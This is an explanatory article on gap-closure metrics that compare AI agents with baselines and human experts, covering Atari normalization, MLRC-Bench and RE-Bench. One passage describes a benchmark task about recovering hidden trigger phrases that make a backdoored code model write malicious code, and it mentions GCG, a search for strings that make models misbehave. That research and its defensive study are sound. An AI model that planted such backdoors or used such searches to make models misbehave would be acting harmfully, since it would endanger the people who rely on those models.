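# Gap-closure metrics for scoring AI agents against baseline and top human solutions

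## How a raw score becomes a comparison with people

Gap-closure metrics score an AI agent's result on a task by where it falls between the results of a simple starting solution and a strong human solution. An agent that does no better than the starting solution scores 0%, one that matches the human solution scores 100%, and one that lands halfway between them scores 50%. Researchers use these metrics mainly in benchmarks of machine learning research and engineering, where an agent receives data, some code and a time limit, and has to produce a better model or a faster program. An agent here is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model run code, use tools and retry.

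The rules exist because raw scores from different tasks cannot be meaningfully averaged. A raw score is the result in the task's own metric, such as accuracy, prediction error or running time. An accuracy of 81, an error of 0.4 and a running time of 212 seconds are on different scales, and higher is better only for accuracy.

Even when every task is scored in points, raw scores are hard to compare because tasks use different scales. Researchers worked out much of this on old Atari video games, and many still use the reference scores that the AI company DeepMind published for those games in 2015, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) does. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and a professional player averages 14.6, a gap of about 35 points. In Private Eye, the scores are 24.9 and 69,571, a gap about 2,000 times as large. Pong therefore has almost no effect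 on an average of raw points over the two games.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari test bed, pointed out that tasks also differ in difficulty. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) adds that in machine learning competitions, the official baseline may be weak on one task and strong on another. A ten-point gain over a weak baseline might therefore be easier and less significant than a two-point gain over a well-tuned one.

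A normalization converts raw scores from different tasks to a common scale so that they can be averaged. Most of the rules below need one or two fixed points. The starter baseline is the working solution that the agent receives, or otherwise the solution whose score is set to zero. In MLRC-Bench, it is a simple model that comes with the competition's starter code. The upper reference is the score that counts as 100%, which may be a competition winner's score, an expert's score, or a published record. The resulting percentage depends on which points are chosen.

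### Three formulas and one task

Take an invented task in which a program has to label images. The starter baseline gets 60% of them right, the best human entry 80%, and the agent 65%. Three formulas turn these numbers into a percentage:

- Gap closed = (agent score − baseline score) / (upper reference − baseline score) = (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 25%
- Share of the top score = agent score / upper reference = 65 / 80 = 81%
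- Gain over baseline = (agent score − baseline score) / baseline score = (65 − 60) / 60 = 8.3%

All three figures are correct. Readers will probably think the agent has nearly caught up with people if they see only the 81%, and that it has hardly improved if they see only the 8.3%.

Most of the 81% comes from the baseline. An agent that returned the starter code unchanged would already get 60/80, or 75%, of the top score. Gap closed subtracts the baseline, so that agent gets 0%, and an agent that damages the code and drops to 55% accuracy gets −25%. Gain over baseline also gives 0% for unchanged code, but its formula leaves out the human score. The 8.3% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that the best human entry gained 33%. Dividing the agent's gain by the human's gives 25%, the same as gap closed.

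Some benchmarks still use the plain ratio. *NatureBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from papers in the Nature family of journals, divides an agent's difference from the published record by that record. This equals the share of the top score minus one, so the invented agent would get −19%. *AI GameStore* (2026) divides a model's points in a video game by the median human's. That seems defensible if a player who achieves nothing scores zero, since the baseline to subtract is then zero.

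Thresholds and ranks don't use the distances between scores. With a threshold, the result depends only on whether the agent reaches a set score. MLE-bench, a benchmark of competitions from the website Kaggle, uses the site's medal cutoffs as thresholds, and its main figure is a medal rate, the percentage of attempts that reach a cutoff. In the invented task, a threshold of 75% accuracy would give the agent the same failing result as the untouched starter code.

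Ranking an agent against people requires the scores of all the human entries. If 200 people entered and 120 scored below the agent's 65%, its leaderboard percentile, the share of human entries it beats, is 60%. Where many entries have similar scores, half a point of accuracy can move the agent thirty places, while near the top, a gain of five points may move it two.

A metric can also leave people out and compare agents only with one another. MLGym, another research benchmark, does this with performance profiles, curves that show the share of tasks on which an agent comes within a given factor of the best agent compared. A simpler version, which *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) uses for game points, gives the worst agent on each task 0 and the best 1. If a second agent reached 62% on the invented task, the first would score 1 and the second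 0, whether the best human stood at 66% or at 99%. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), for example, one algorithm scored 1.0 on the game Venture although no program in the comparison came anywhere near human play.

### What survives a change of metric

The organizers of the invented task could equally have published the same results as error rates: 40% for the baseline, 20% for the best human and 35% for the agent. Gap closed would be (35 − 40) / (20 − 40), which is still 25%. The share of the top score would become 35/20, or 175%, which one has to invert (to 57%) so that higher means better. The gain over baseline would become a 12.5% cut in errors instead of an 8.3% rise in accuracy.

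The table restates the same three results in several metrics, with every ratio oriented so that higher is better.

| Metric | Baseline | Agent | Best human | Gap closed | Share of the top score | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 65 | 80 | 25% | 81% | 8.3% |
| Points above a 50% chance level | 10 | 15 | 30 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate (%) | 40 | 35 | 20 | 25% | 57% | 12.5% |
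| Minus the logarithm of the error (as a fraction) | 0.398 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 19% | 65% | 15% |
| Images per mistake | 2.5 | 2.86 | 5 | 14% | 57% | 14% |

Simple algebra explains the first three rows. Suppose we multiply every score by a number *a* and then add a number *b*. In gap closed, *b* cancels within each difference and *a* cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the result stays the same. Converting accuracy to error is the case *a* = −1, *b* = 100. In a plain ratio, *a* cancels but *b* does not, so shifting the zero point changes the answer. For example, if the images fall into two equally common classes, random guessing gets 50% right, and points above chance are as reasonable a metric as accuracy. In that metric, the agent has half of the top score instead of four fifths.

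Gap closed is a ratio of two differences, so it needs only what Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, calls an interval scale, where equal steps mean equal amounts but the zero is a convention. The other two formulas need a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as weight does. Many task metrics have no true zero. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) illustrates the difference with temperature. The statement that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's has no clear meaning until one names the thermometer scale, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same in Fahrenheit and centigrade.

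In Pong, a plain ratio of scores is misleading because it doesn't subtract the random-play baseline. Random play scores −20.7 points and the professional scores 14.6. An agent that averages 0 has 0% of the professional's score, but it has closed 59% of the gap between random play and the professional. Dividing its 20.7-point improvement by the baseline of −20.7 gives −100%, which makes the improvement look like a decline.

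A nonlinear transform of the score changes the gap closed. On a logarithmic scale of error, equal steps represent equal proportional cuts in the number of mistakes, so the agent's cut from 40 to 35 closes log(40/35) / log(40/20), or about 19%, of the gap to the human. Measuring the number of images labeled per mistake lowers the figure further, to 14%.

Which figure is right depends on whether cutting error from 40% to 35% is as much of an achievement as cutting it from 25% to 20%, and the formula doesn't determine that. AIRS-Bench, a suite of 20 tasks from machine learning papers, gives more weight to progress near the optimum. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark does this by taking the logarithm of a score's distance from the best possible score before computing the gap. For the invented agent, this lowers the result. For an agent that overtook the human and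 reached 90% accuracy, it would raise the result from 150% to 200%.

Any transform that keeps the order of the entries, such as a logarithm, leaves ranks and threshold results unchanged. The agent stays ahead of the same 120 people and on the same side of the threshold. But ranks form what Stevens called an ordinal scale, on which the steps may have any size. Stevens warned that a mean over such a scale is in error to the extent that the steps are unequal.

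### Averaging over tasks

Gap closed can produce extreme scores when the best human barely beats the baseline, because it divides by the difference between them. If the best human in the invented task had reached only 61%, the same agent at 65% would score 500%, and an agent at 55% would score −500%. One such task among ten would move the average by 50 percentage points in either direction. For this reason, *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents at tuning the settings of training runs, bounds each task's score between −1 and 1. This limits the effect of narrow gaps but also hides how much an agent beat the reference by.

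Taking the median over tasks is an older remedy. *The Arcade Learning Environment* describes a learning algorithm that looked far superior on the average of normalized scores, entirely because of one game, Zaxxon. Its advantage was much smaller on the median.

The choice of mean also affects the overall score. *AI GameStore* sets the median human score at 100 in each of 100 games, clips model scores to between 1 and 10,000, and takes the geometric mean, which low scores pull down sharply. The best model scored 8.5 in February 2026. Models scored between 10 and 30 on most of the games where they made progress, but they made almost no progress on roughly a third of the games. A model that scored 20 on two thirds of the games and the minimum of 1 on the rest would have an ordinary mean of about 14 and a geometric mean of about 7.

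Gap closed defines 0 and 100% the same way on every task, but equal scores between those points don't necessarily represent equally good work, as they ideally would. Closing 25% of the gap may take a weekend of tuning on one task and a new idea on another, and no choice of mean corrects for that difference.

### Where the formula comes from

*The Arcade Learning Environment* gave the general formula in 2012: (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). It lists human scores among several options for the minimum and maximum, with the caveat that people often play without trying to maximize points and bring knowledge that a program lacks. DeepMind nevertheless used human scores to evaluate its game-playing program, DQN. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) presents the results on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%. DQN scored above 75%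 on more than half of 49 games.

This "human-normalized score" became the usual measure for Atari programs, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still uses it. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also describes a variant that limits each game's normalized score to between 0 and 1.

The main dispute has been over which human's score should count as 100%. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the world records on the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, and found a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading program, had a median of about 200% on that scale, which looks superhuman. When the same formula used the records as the upper reference, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

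The second ancestor has no person in it at all. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and studied a stand-in: a strong language model that learns from the error-prone labels of a weak one. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

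PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak one, and "strong ceiling" is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. In 2023, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks with a GPT-2-level supervisor, and nearly 80% with an improved training method. It recovered roughly 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

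Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) later used the measure to compare AI agents with human researchers. Two human researchers spent seven days on the weak-to-strong problem and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on held-out mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding, but brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

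*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applies the same formula to safety tests, using a perfect score as the upper reference. With this reference, the invented agent has closed 5 of the 40 points between the baseline and a perfect score, or 12.5%. Its errors have fallen by the same percentage.

Zhang and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues for the linear transformation in MLRC-Bench. The competition's baseline replaces the weak model, and the top human entry replaces the ceiling.

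## MLRC-Bench: the gap to the winner of a research competition

MLRC-Bench uses gap closed as its main score, with the winning entry from a research competition at a machine learning conference or workshop as the upper reference. The competition's organizers publish an open problem, some data and a simple working solution, and research teams try to beat that solution. The two fixed points of the scale, the organizers' solution and the winning entry, therefore exist before any agent starts.

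Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether agents can devise new methods rather than apply known ones well. They left out problems that a standard algorithm or an exhaustive search over settings would solve, and they required public code, data and scoring scripts. Seven competitions met these conditions.

### The seven competitions

| Competition | Venue | What an entry has to do | Metric | Time limit | GPU memory |
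|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM merging | NeurIPS 2024 | Combine specialized language models into one generalist | Accuracy, overlap with reference texts | 1 hour | 48 GB |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | NeurIPS 2024 | Find hidden phrases that make a model write malicious code | Similarity to the true phrases, success rate of the phrases found | 0.5 hours | 48 GB |
| Temporal action localization | ECCV 2024 workshop | Mark where each action in a video starts and ends, and name it | Mean average precision | 0.5 hours | 16 GB |
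| Rainfall prediction | NeurIPS 2023 | Forecast rain in fine detail from an hour of coarser satellite images | Critical success index | 0.5 hours | 48 GB |
| Machine unlearning | NeurIPS 2023 | Make a trained image classifier forget part of its training data | Quality of forgetting, accuracy | 0.5 hours | 16 GB |
| Next product recommendation | KDD Cup 2023 | Predict which product an online shopper will turn to next | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.5 hours | 16 GB |
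| Cross-domain meta-learning | NeurIPS 2022 | Learn new image classes from 1 to 20 examples each | Accuracy, adjusted for guessing | 3.5 hours | 16 GB |

The time and memory limits apply to the agent's finished method when it runs on the test data. They are meant to reward efficient methods over brute force.

Two of the tasks have a large effect on the results. One is machine unlearning, where the entry receives a classifier that predicts a person's age group from a photo of their face, a "forget set" of training photos, and a "retain set" with the rest. It has to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set but is still accurate on everything else. During development, the agent works with a different dataset, CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, and the face photos are used only in the test.

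In the backdoor trigger recovery task, the organizers trained a code-writing language model to produce specific malicious code when its prompt contains specific phrases. An entry takes the malicious code as input and must output the phrases that trigger it, each at most ten tokens (word fragments) long. The development model has five known phrase-code pairs, and the test models have dozens of secret ones.

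Zhang and colleagues also preferred recent competitions, so that language models would be less likely to have seen the winning solutions in training. This protection is uneven because three of the competitions date from 2024, three from 2023, and the meta-learning one from 2022. They planned to add new competitions over time and retire those that agents had mastered.

### From edited code to a percentage

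For each task, the agent gets a problem description and starter code, which contains the baseline model and the training and evaluation scripts. Zhang and colleagues reorganized the code for all seven competitions into the same layout, so that a single command runs a method on either the development or test data. The agent can change files only in the methods folder. It can read the evaluation scripts but not edit them, and it cannot see the test data.

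The score then comes about in six steps:

1. The agent edits the code as often as it likes, and the benchmark saves a snapshot after every change.
2. Whenever the agent runs its method on the development data, the benchmark records the result next to the current snapshot.
3. At the end of the trial, the benchmark picks the snapshot with the best development result and runs it on the test data.
4. The gap-closed formula converts the test result into a percentage.
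5. The agent repeats the whole trial eight times, and its best percentage counts as its score for the task.
6. The mean over the seven tasks is the agent's overall score.

The third step prevents an agent from tuning its method to the test data within a trial. But the choice among the eight trials uses the test results, which favors the agent. The benchmark also records each method's running time and number of lines of code, but neither affects the percentage.

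The raw differences can be small, as in the unlearning task. Inspect Evals, a collection of AI evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists raw scores of 0.0609 for the baseline and 0.0985 for the competition's winner. A method that scored 0.0797 would have closed half of the gap, and each percentage point of the gap equals about 0.0004 in raw score.

Zhang and colleagues use the competition's original test set where possible, either on their own machines or by submitting to its online leaderboard. Otherwise, they split the existing development data into new development and test sets. They then rerun the top human solution, if available, on the new test set and use its score as the 100% mark. Without the rerun, the agent and the winner would have been tested on different data, and part of the gap between them could be due to one test set being harder. The rerun is possible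 only if the winner published a solution that others can reproduce.

### What the agents scored

Zhang and colleagues tested five language models inside MLAB, a general-purpose scaffold from an earlier benchmark, MLAgentBench. At each step, the model writes its reasoning, chooses an action, such as reading a file, editing a script or running it, and then receives the result. Trials usually had a limit of 50 steps and five hours, but those for rainfall prediction had a limit of 100 steps and ten hours.

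The table gives the percentage of the gap that each model closed, taking the best of eight trials.

| Task | Gemini-exp-1206 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 43.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 14.6 |
| Backdoor triggers | 12.9 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 39.9 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 6.2 | −18.0 | 3.6 | −94.7 |
| LLM merging | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
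| Product recommendation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Action localization | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Meta-learning | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Mean | 9.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.2 | −5.2 |

Gemini-exp-1206, an experimental model that Google later renamed Gemini 2.0 Pro, closed the most of the gap, averaging 9.3%. About two thirds of that comes from rainfall prediction, and its mean over the other six tasks is 3.7%. No model closed more than 3% of the gap on action localization, meta-learning or product recommendation, and all five ended below the baseline on meta-learning. Four got the same meta-learning score, −4.9%, which suggests that they submitted much the same code.

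Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result of any model on backdoor triggers, but it has the worst mean because it scored −94.7% on unlearning. That corresponds to a raw score of about 0.025, less than half of the baseline's 0.061. Over the other six tasks, Claude's mean is 9.7%, almost the same as Gemini's 9.9%. An agent that submitted the starter code unchanged would score about 0% on every task and have a higher overall mean than Claude.

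Claude's unlearning method first trained the classifier to do badly on the forget set, then trained it again on the retain set to repair the damage. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these two aims conflict, and that pursuing both at every training step would have balanced them better. The switch from CIFAR-10 in development to faces in the test may also have hurt Claude's result. In at least one trial, its code beat the baseline on the development images but fell below it on the test.

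A failure on LLM merging was much milder. The baseline averages the models' parameters, and o3-mini used the median instead, which did slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the median being less stable when there are few models. That explanation seems incomplete, because the task had only two models to merge and the median of two numbers is normally their average. A more likely cause is that PyTorch, the software library o3-mini's code uses, returns the lower of the two numbers instead.

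Much of the shortfall seems to come from ordinary engineering problems. Zhang and colleagues used other language models to label the steps in all 56 of Gemini's trials. Gemini called a tool with wrong arguments in 11.5% of its steps, often using names it had made up. It fixed only 17.2% of the errors that came up when it ran its code. It spent very few steps analyzing the problem or generating ideas, and in many trials it submitted without much refinement.

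More editing didn't reliably help either. On average across the tasks, the models' code grew longer and slower during a trial. GPT-4o and Claude kept improving gradually on the development data, while the other models leveled off after a few rounds. A low score on MLRC-Bench can therefore mean an agent had no good idea, or that it had one but couldn't get it to work in a large codebase.

### Runs with an idea supplied

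One way to separate the two causes is to give the agent an idea and have it do only the implementation. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. In one set of runs, they gave it human ideas from research papers or top competitors' reports. In another, they gave it ideas from CoI-Agent, a program that uses OpenAI's o1 model to arrange research papers into chains and suggest what might come next.

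GPT-4o closed a mean of 5.4% of the gap on its own, about 3.5% with human ideas, and about 7.1% with AI ideas. The last two means come from dividing its percentage gains over the baseline by the winners' gains. The drop with human ideas is entirely due to rainfall prediction, where GPT-4o fell from 47.5% to about 12%. Over the other six tasks, its mean rose from −1.6% to about 2% with human ideas and to slightly less with AI ideas. Most of that rise came from unlearning, where its score went from −18% to above zero with both kinds of idea.

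A second analysis seemed more favorable to the ideas. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success if it closed at least 5% of the gap, and estimated the chance of at least one success in a given number of trials. Good ideas raised that chance considerably, and human ideas raised it more than AI ideas did. This is compatible with the first finding, which considers only the best of eight trials, so a single lucky run without any supplied idea can match or beat eight solid ones. The second analysis measures how often a trial clears a low bar, so GPT-4o's 12% on rainfall counts as a success just as its 47.5% did.

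Zhang and colleagues also asked whether it is better to try many ideas or to try one idea many times. With a budget of eight trials, the agent's results did not differ significantly between trying one idea eight times, two ideas four times each, and four ideas twice each. They think that further attempts at a good idea soon stop improving the results.

### Eight levels and the 5% line

The 5% threshold comes from a scale of eight capability levels, which Zhang and colleagues use alongside the percentages. Each trial gets one level.

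| Level | Name | What the trial achieved |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | No valid output | No usable result on either the development data or the test data |
| L2 | Test submission failure | Ran on the development data, but gave no valid test result |
| L3 | Unimproved but valid | Valid results, all below the baseline |
| L4 | Overfitting | Above the baseline in development, below it on the test |
| L5 | Baseline-comparable | Closed less than 5% of the gap |
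| L6 | Notable gains | Closed between 5% and 50% |
| L7 | Near human-level | Closed between 50% and 100% |
| L8 | Superhuman | Beat the top human entry with a novel idea of its own |

The bottom half of the scale shows whether an agent ever improved on the baseline during development, which a percentage score such as −4.9% does not. On meta-learning, Gemini reached L4, while the other four models never got past L3.

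Zhang and colleagues count L6 as success because they consider that a meaningful part of the gap has then been closed. Of the 35 model-task pairs, 12 reached L6 and none reached L7. The L6 band is wide, so it includes both Gemini's 5.6% on unlearning and GPT-4o's 47.5% on rainfall. Its lower cutoff also separates results that are practically the same. Gemini and Claude closed just under 5% of the gap on LLM merging, which the results table rounds to 5.0%, but both were rated L5.

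The choice of threshold can change which model looks best. Llama 3.1 405B succeeded more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost much less, although each of those two had the best result on one of the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues write in their commentary that agents reached L6 only on rainfall prediction and backdoor triggers. Their table of levels also gives L6 on unlearning to Gemini, to Llama, and to GPT-4o with either kind of supplied idea. The gap-closed scores support the table, though the unlearning gains of Gemini and Llama barely exceed the threshold. For this task, 5% of the gap is the difference between raw scores of 0.0609 and 0.0627.

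L8 is the only level that requires novelty, while the percentage measures only performance. To test whether novelty and performance are related, Zhang and colleagues had o1 rate how innovative each agent's method was and compared the ratings with the test results. The correlation was −0.06, or practically none. They conclude that a language model's assessment of an idea is a poor guide to whether it will work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, accept this but add that the low correlation doesn't show that the ratings are wrong about novelty, because how well a method performs doesn't reveal whether it is new.

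### Why two tasks were easier

The second of those cases probably applies to rainfall prediction. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o probably did so well there because similar solutions, which are variants of U-Net, are easy to find online. U-Net is a neural network design from 2015 that turns one image into another, which is close to what the task requires. If they are right, the task that contributes most to the agents' scores required little invention, even though the benchmark was built to test invention. The doubled limits on steps and hours, which no other task had, may also have helped.

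MLRC-Bench attributes the results on the backdoor triggers task to a very weak baseline. The baseline uses GCG, a published method that searches for strings of text that make a language model misbehave. Its guesses on this task are close to random, so almost any sensible approach improves on them. But a weak baseline also widens the gap to the winner, so it raises an agent's percentage only if the first improvements over guessing are easy. They seem to have been easy here, as all five models closed at least 6% of the gap. Claude's 39.9%, three times the next best score, is harder to explain by the baseline alone. By the benchmark's own measures, Claude's solution was also slow and complicated.

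### Later results

All of these scores are for models that newer ones have long since replaced. No scores for the leading models of 2026 seem to have been published, so how much of the gap a current agent would close is unknown. The benchmark has a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, but the version of the paper in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings still gives 9.3% as the best result. A Stanford database of benchmark results lists seven entries for MLRC-Bench, the same number as in the original experiments, which tested five models alone and GPT-4o with each of two kinds of ideas. The October 2026 survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cites only the original findings.

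There has been one partial repetition, with an old model. The developer who adapted the benchmark for Inspect Evals ran GPT-4o again and got these scores, shown next to the original ones:

| Task | Original GPT-4o score | Inspect Evals score |
|---|---|---|
| Action localization | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| LLM merging | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Meta-learning | −4.9 | −2.9 |
| Product recommendation | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Rainfall | 47.5 | No result |
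| Unlearning | −18.0 | −3.4 |
| Backdoor triggers | 10.4 | −0.3 |

The rainfall data was no longer available, so the results exclude the task that had raised every model's mean. GPT-4o did not repeat its success on backdoor triggers. The developer notes that the original scores are the best of eight trials, and that some models may have got a task right by chance in one of them.

The Inspect Evals version also has different rules. It doesn't save snapshots, and it tests whichever method the agent ran last. It scores a run that ends in an error as 0, so a crash would rank above Claude's unlearning code, which ran but scored below 0. In the developer's experience, agents had trouble getting any test result within the 50-message limit, and the results they did get were often those of the unchanged baseline.

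An unchanged baseline should score exactly 0%, but none of the six new scores is 0. If some of them come from the unchanged baseline, differences between runs or machines can shift a score by a few percentage points, which is close to the 5% that counts as success.

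## RE-Bench: the gap to an expert's reference solution under equal time

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) also scores agents by the gap they close, but its upper reference is an expert's solution instead of a competition's winning entry. Wijk and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, has used it in its evaluations. The benchmark has seven machine learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. The agent starts from a working solution that scores 0, and the expert's reference solution scores 1, which corresponds to 100% in MLRC-Bench. The reference solution is good but not necessarily the best possible, so agents can score above 1.

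Wijk and colleagues also had human experts attempt the tasks under time limits and scored them on the same scale, whereas MLRC-Bench sets the top human entry at 100%, however long the team worked on it. An expert with only two hours on a RE-Bench task may score far below the reference solution's 1, so an agent can fall short of that solution and still beat people who had the same amount of time.

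### From seconds to a score

The score on Optimize LLM Foundry depends heavily on how running time is converted into a score. The agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing language model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the script initially took 300 seconds, the human reference solution cut this to 94 seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 47. The company describes this as double the human-normalized baseline score, but doesn't give the formula.

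The gap-closed formula gives a different score for each way of expressing the running time:

| Metric | Starting solution | Expert reference | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per run | 300 | 94 | 47 | 1.23 |
| Logarithm of the seconds | 5.70 | 4.54 | 3.85 | 1.60 |
| Runs per hour | 12 | 38.3 | 76.6 | 2.46 |

None of these equals 2. The "double" probably comes from dividing 94 by 47, which compares the two running times without accounting for the starting solution.

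The metric also determines how far above 1 an agent can score. On a linear scale in seconds, even a script that finished instantly would score only 300/206, or 1.46. On the logarithmic scale, each halving of the running time adds another 0.6, so the score has no upper limit.

### Agents and experts with the same number of hours

In 2024, Wijk and colleagues found that human experts benefited much more from extra time than AI agents did. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the agents scored slightly lower than the experts, and with 32 hours, about half as high.

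*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to replicate AI research papers, found a similar pattern. OpenAI's o1 model led at first, but its score mostly leveled off after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. The human scores rose slowly in the first few hours, perhaps because the participants were still reading the paper. If something similar happened in RE-Bench, the two-hour comparison measured many of the experts before their work had raised their scores.

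The experts also had access to AI tools, as Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) point out in a later METR study that used RE-Bench. The human scores therefore show what experts could do with the AI assistants of 2024. Experts with current tools would probably do better, but developers still compare new models with the original human results.

Equal time also doesn't mean that an agent works continuously for 32 hours. The rules allow many short attempts in place of one long one, as long as the total stays within the budget. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company did this:

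1. The agent gets two hours per attempt, so a budget of 32 hours pays for 16 attempts.
2. The company runs 24 attempts at each task and repeatedly draws random samples of 16 from them.
3. It takes the best score in each sample.
4. The spread of these best scores gives the confidence interval.

This method rewards an agent for occasional successes. Suppose that 23 of 24 attempts achieve nothing and one matches the expert. If the samples are drawn with replacement, as is usual, about half will include the successful attempt and score 1, and the rest will score 0. The agent therefore has a roughly even chance of matching the expert within the budget.

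Taking the best attempt is reasonable when the agent can see its scores, because it could pick the best solution itself. The Scaling Law Experiment task hides the score from the agent, so Google DeepMind uses the average over attempts there. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) also used a "best-of-k" scaffold, which makes several attempts and keeps the best.

### What "four times" depends on

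The 2024 result is a ratio between two fractions of a gap, and it depends on where the scale's zero is set. It does not mean that the agents' programs were four times as good, or that the agents worked four times as fast.

In a hypothetical task, the starting script runs for 300 seconds and the expert's reference solution runs for 100. For simplicity, the score is the fraction of this 200-second gap that a solution closes. After two hours, a human has cut the running time to 280 seconds and scores 0.1, while an agent has cut it to 220 seconds and scores 0.4. The agent's score is four times the human's, but its script takes only 21% less time to run.

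The table shows how the ratio would change if the benchmark's designers had supplied a slightly better or worse starting script, but the human and the agent had each still ended up with the same program. It also includes a result after 32 hours, when the human has reached 120 seconds and the agent 210.

| Starting script | Human, 2 hours | Agent, 2 hours | Agent/human, 2 hours | Human, 32 hours | Agent, 32 hours | Agent/human, 32 hours |
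|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 seconds | 0.05 | 0.37 | 7.0 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 300 seconds | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 340 seconds | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The two-hour ratio ranges from 2 to 7 even though the programs are the same, while the 32-hour ratio stays close to one half. The human's two-hour score is close to zero, so a small shift of the zero point changes it by a large factor. After 32 hours, both scores are far enough from zero that the shift hardly changes their ratio.

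On a single task, the expert's reference solution does not affect either ratio, because dividing one score by the other cancels the width of the gap. It does affect the ratio of two averages over several tasks, because it determines how much each task counts.

This makes "four times" a much less stable figure than "half as much". Who was ahead is a safer conclusion, because on any one task, moving the zero point can't change whether the agent or the human scored higher. The change in the lead between two and 32 hours is therefore stronger evidence than the size of the early advantage.

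### Averages above 1

By late 2025, the best agents matched the reference solutions on average. Google DeepMind reports a human-normalized average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) in its Deep Think mode, where that model reasons for longer.

The 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to be the newest average that a developer has published, though Google has since surpassed that model. In July 2026, Google still relied on this result for a newer model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) argues that the newer model has no meaningful new capabilities in the areas Google's safety framework covers, so the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are enough.

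An agent can average above 1 without beating the expert on most tasks, because large gains over the reference on some tasks can outweigh shortfalls on others. Google's average for Gemini 3 Pro covers five tasks, because the company left out two that require internet access. If Gemini 3.1 Pro took the same five, an average of 1.27 could come from scoring 1.27 on each task, or from scoring 2.5 on two and 0.45 on the other three.

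The result on Optimize LLM Foundry illustrates how much a single task can matter. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's score there was 1.23, as it would be in seconds, its other four scores average 1.28. If the score was 2.46, as it would be in runs per hour, the other four average 0.97, just short of the reference. The same overall average could therefore come from an agent that typically beats the expert or from one that typically falls just short.

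Progress between models can be uneven across tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, but about the same on the other three tasks. The average score alone would make this look like a general improvement in research engineering.

An average of 1.27 also doesn't show that the agent would beat human experts given 32 hours, because the experts' own average for that budget isn't necessarily 1. "Human-normalized" refers only to the reference solution, which is a separate standard from the timed experts' performance.

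### Counting the tasks on which agents win

A pass rate keeps a few very high scores from skewing the result. Bloom and colleagues needed one because they measure models by a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They count a RE-Bench attempt as a success if it reaches the mean score of the human experts who spent seven to nine hours on the task, so an agent may be able to pass with a score below 1.

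Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates calculated from METR's published run logs:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Grok 4 | 44% |

Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate of 97% across seven tasks leaves little doubt that it did well on all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score of 1.27 can't establish the same. But once a model passes nearly every time, its pass rate can't distinguish it from a much stronger model, while an average score can keep rising as models improve.

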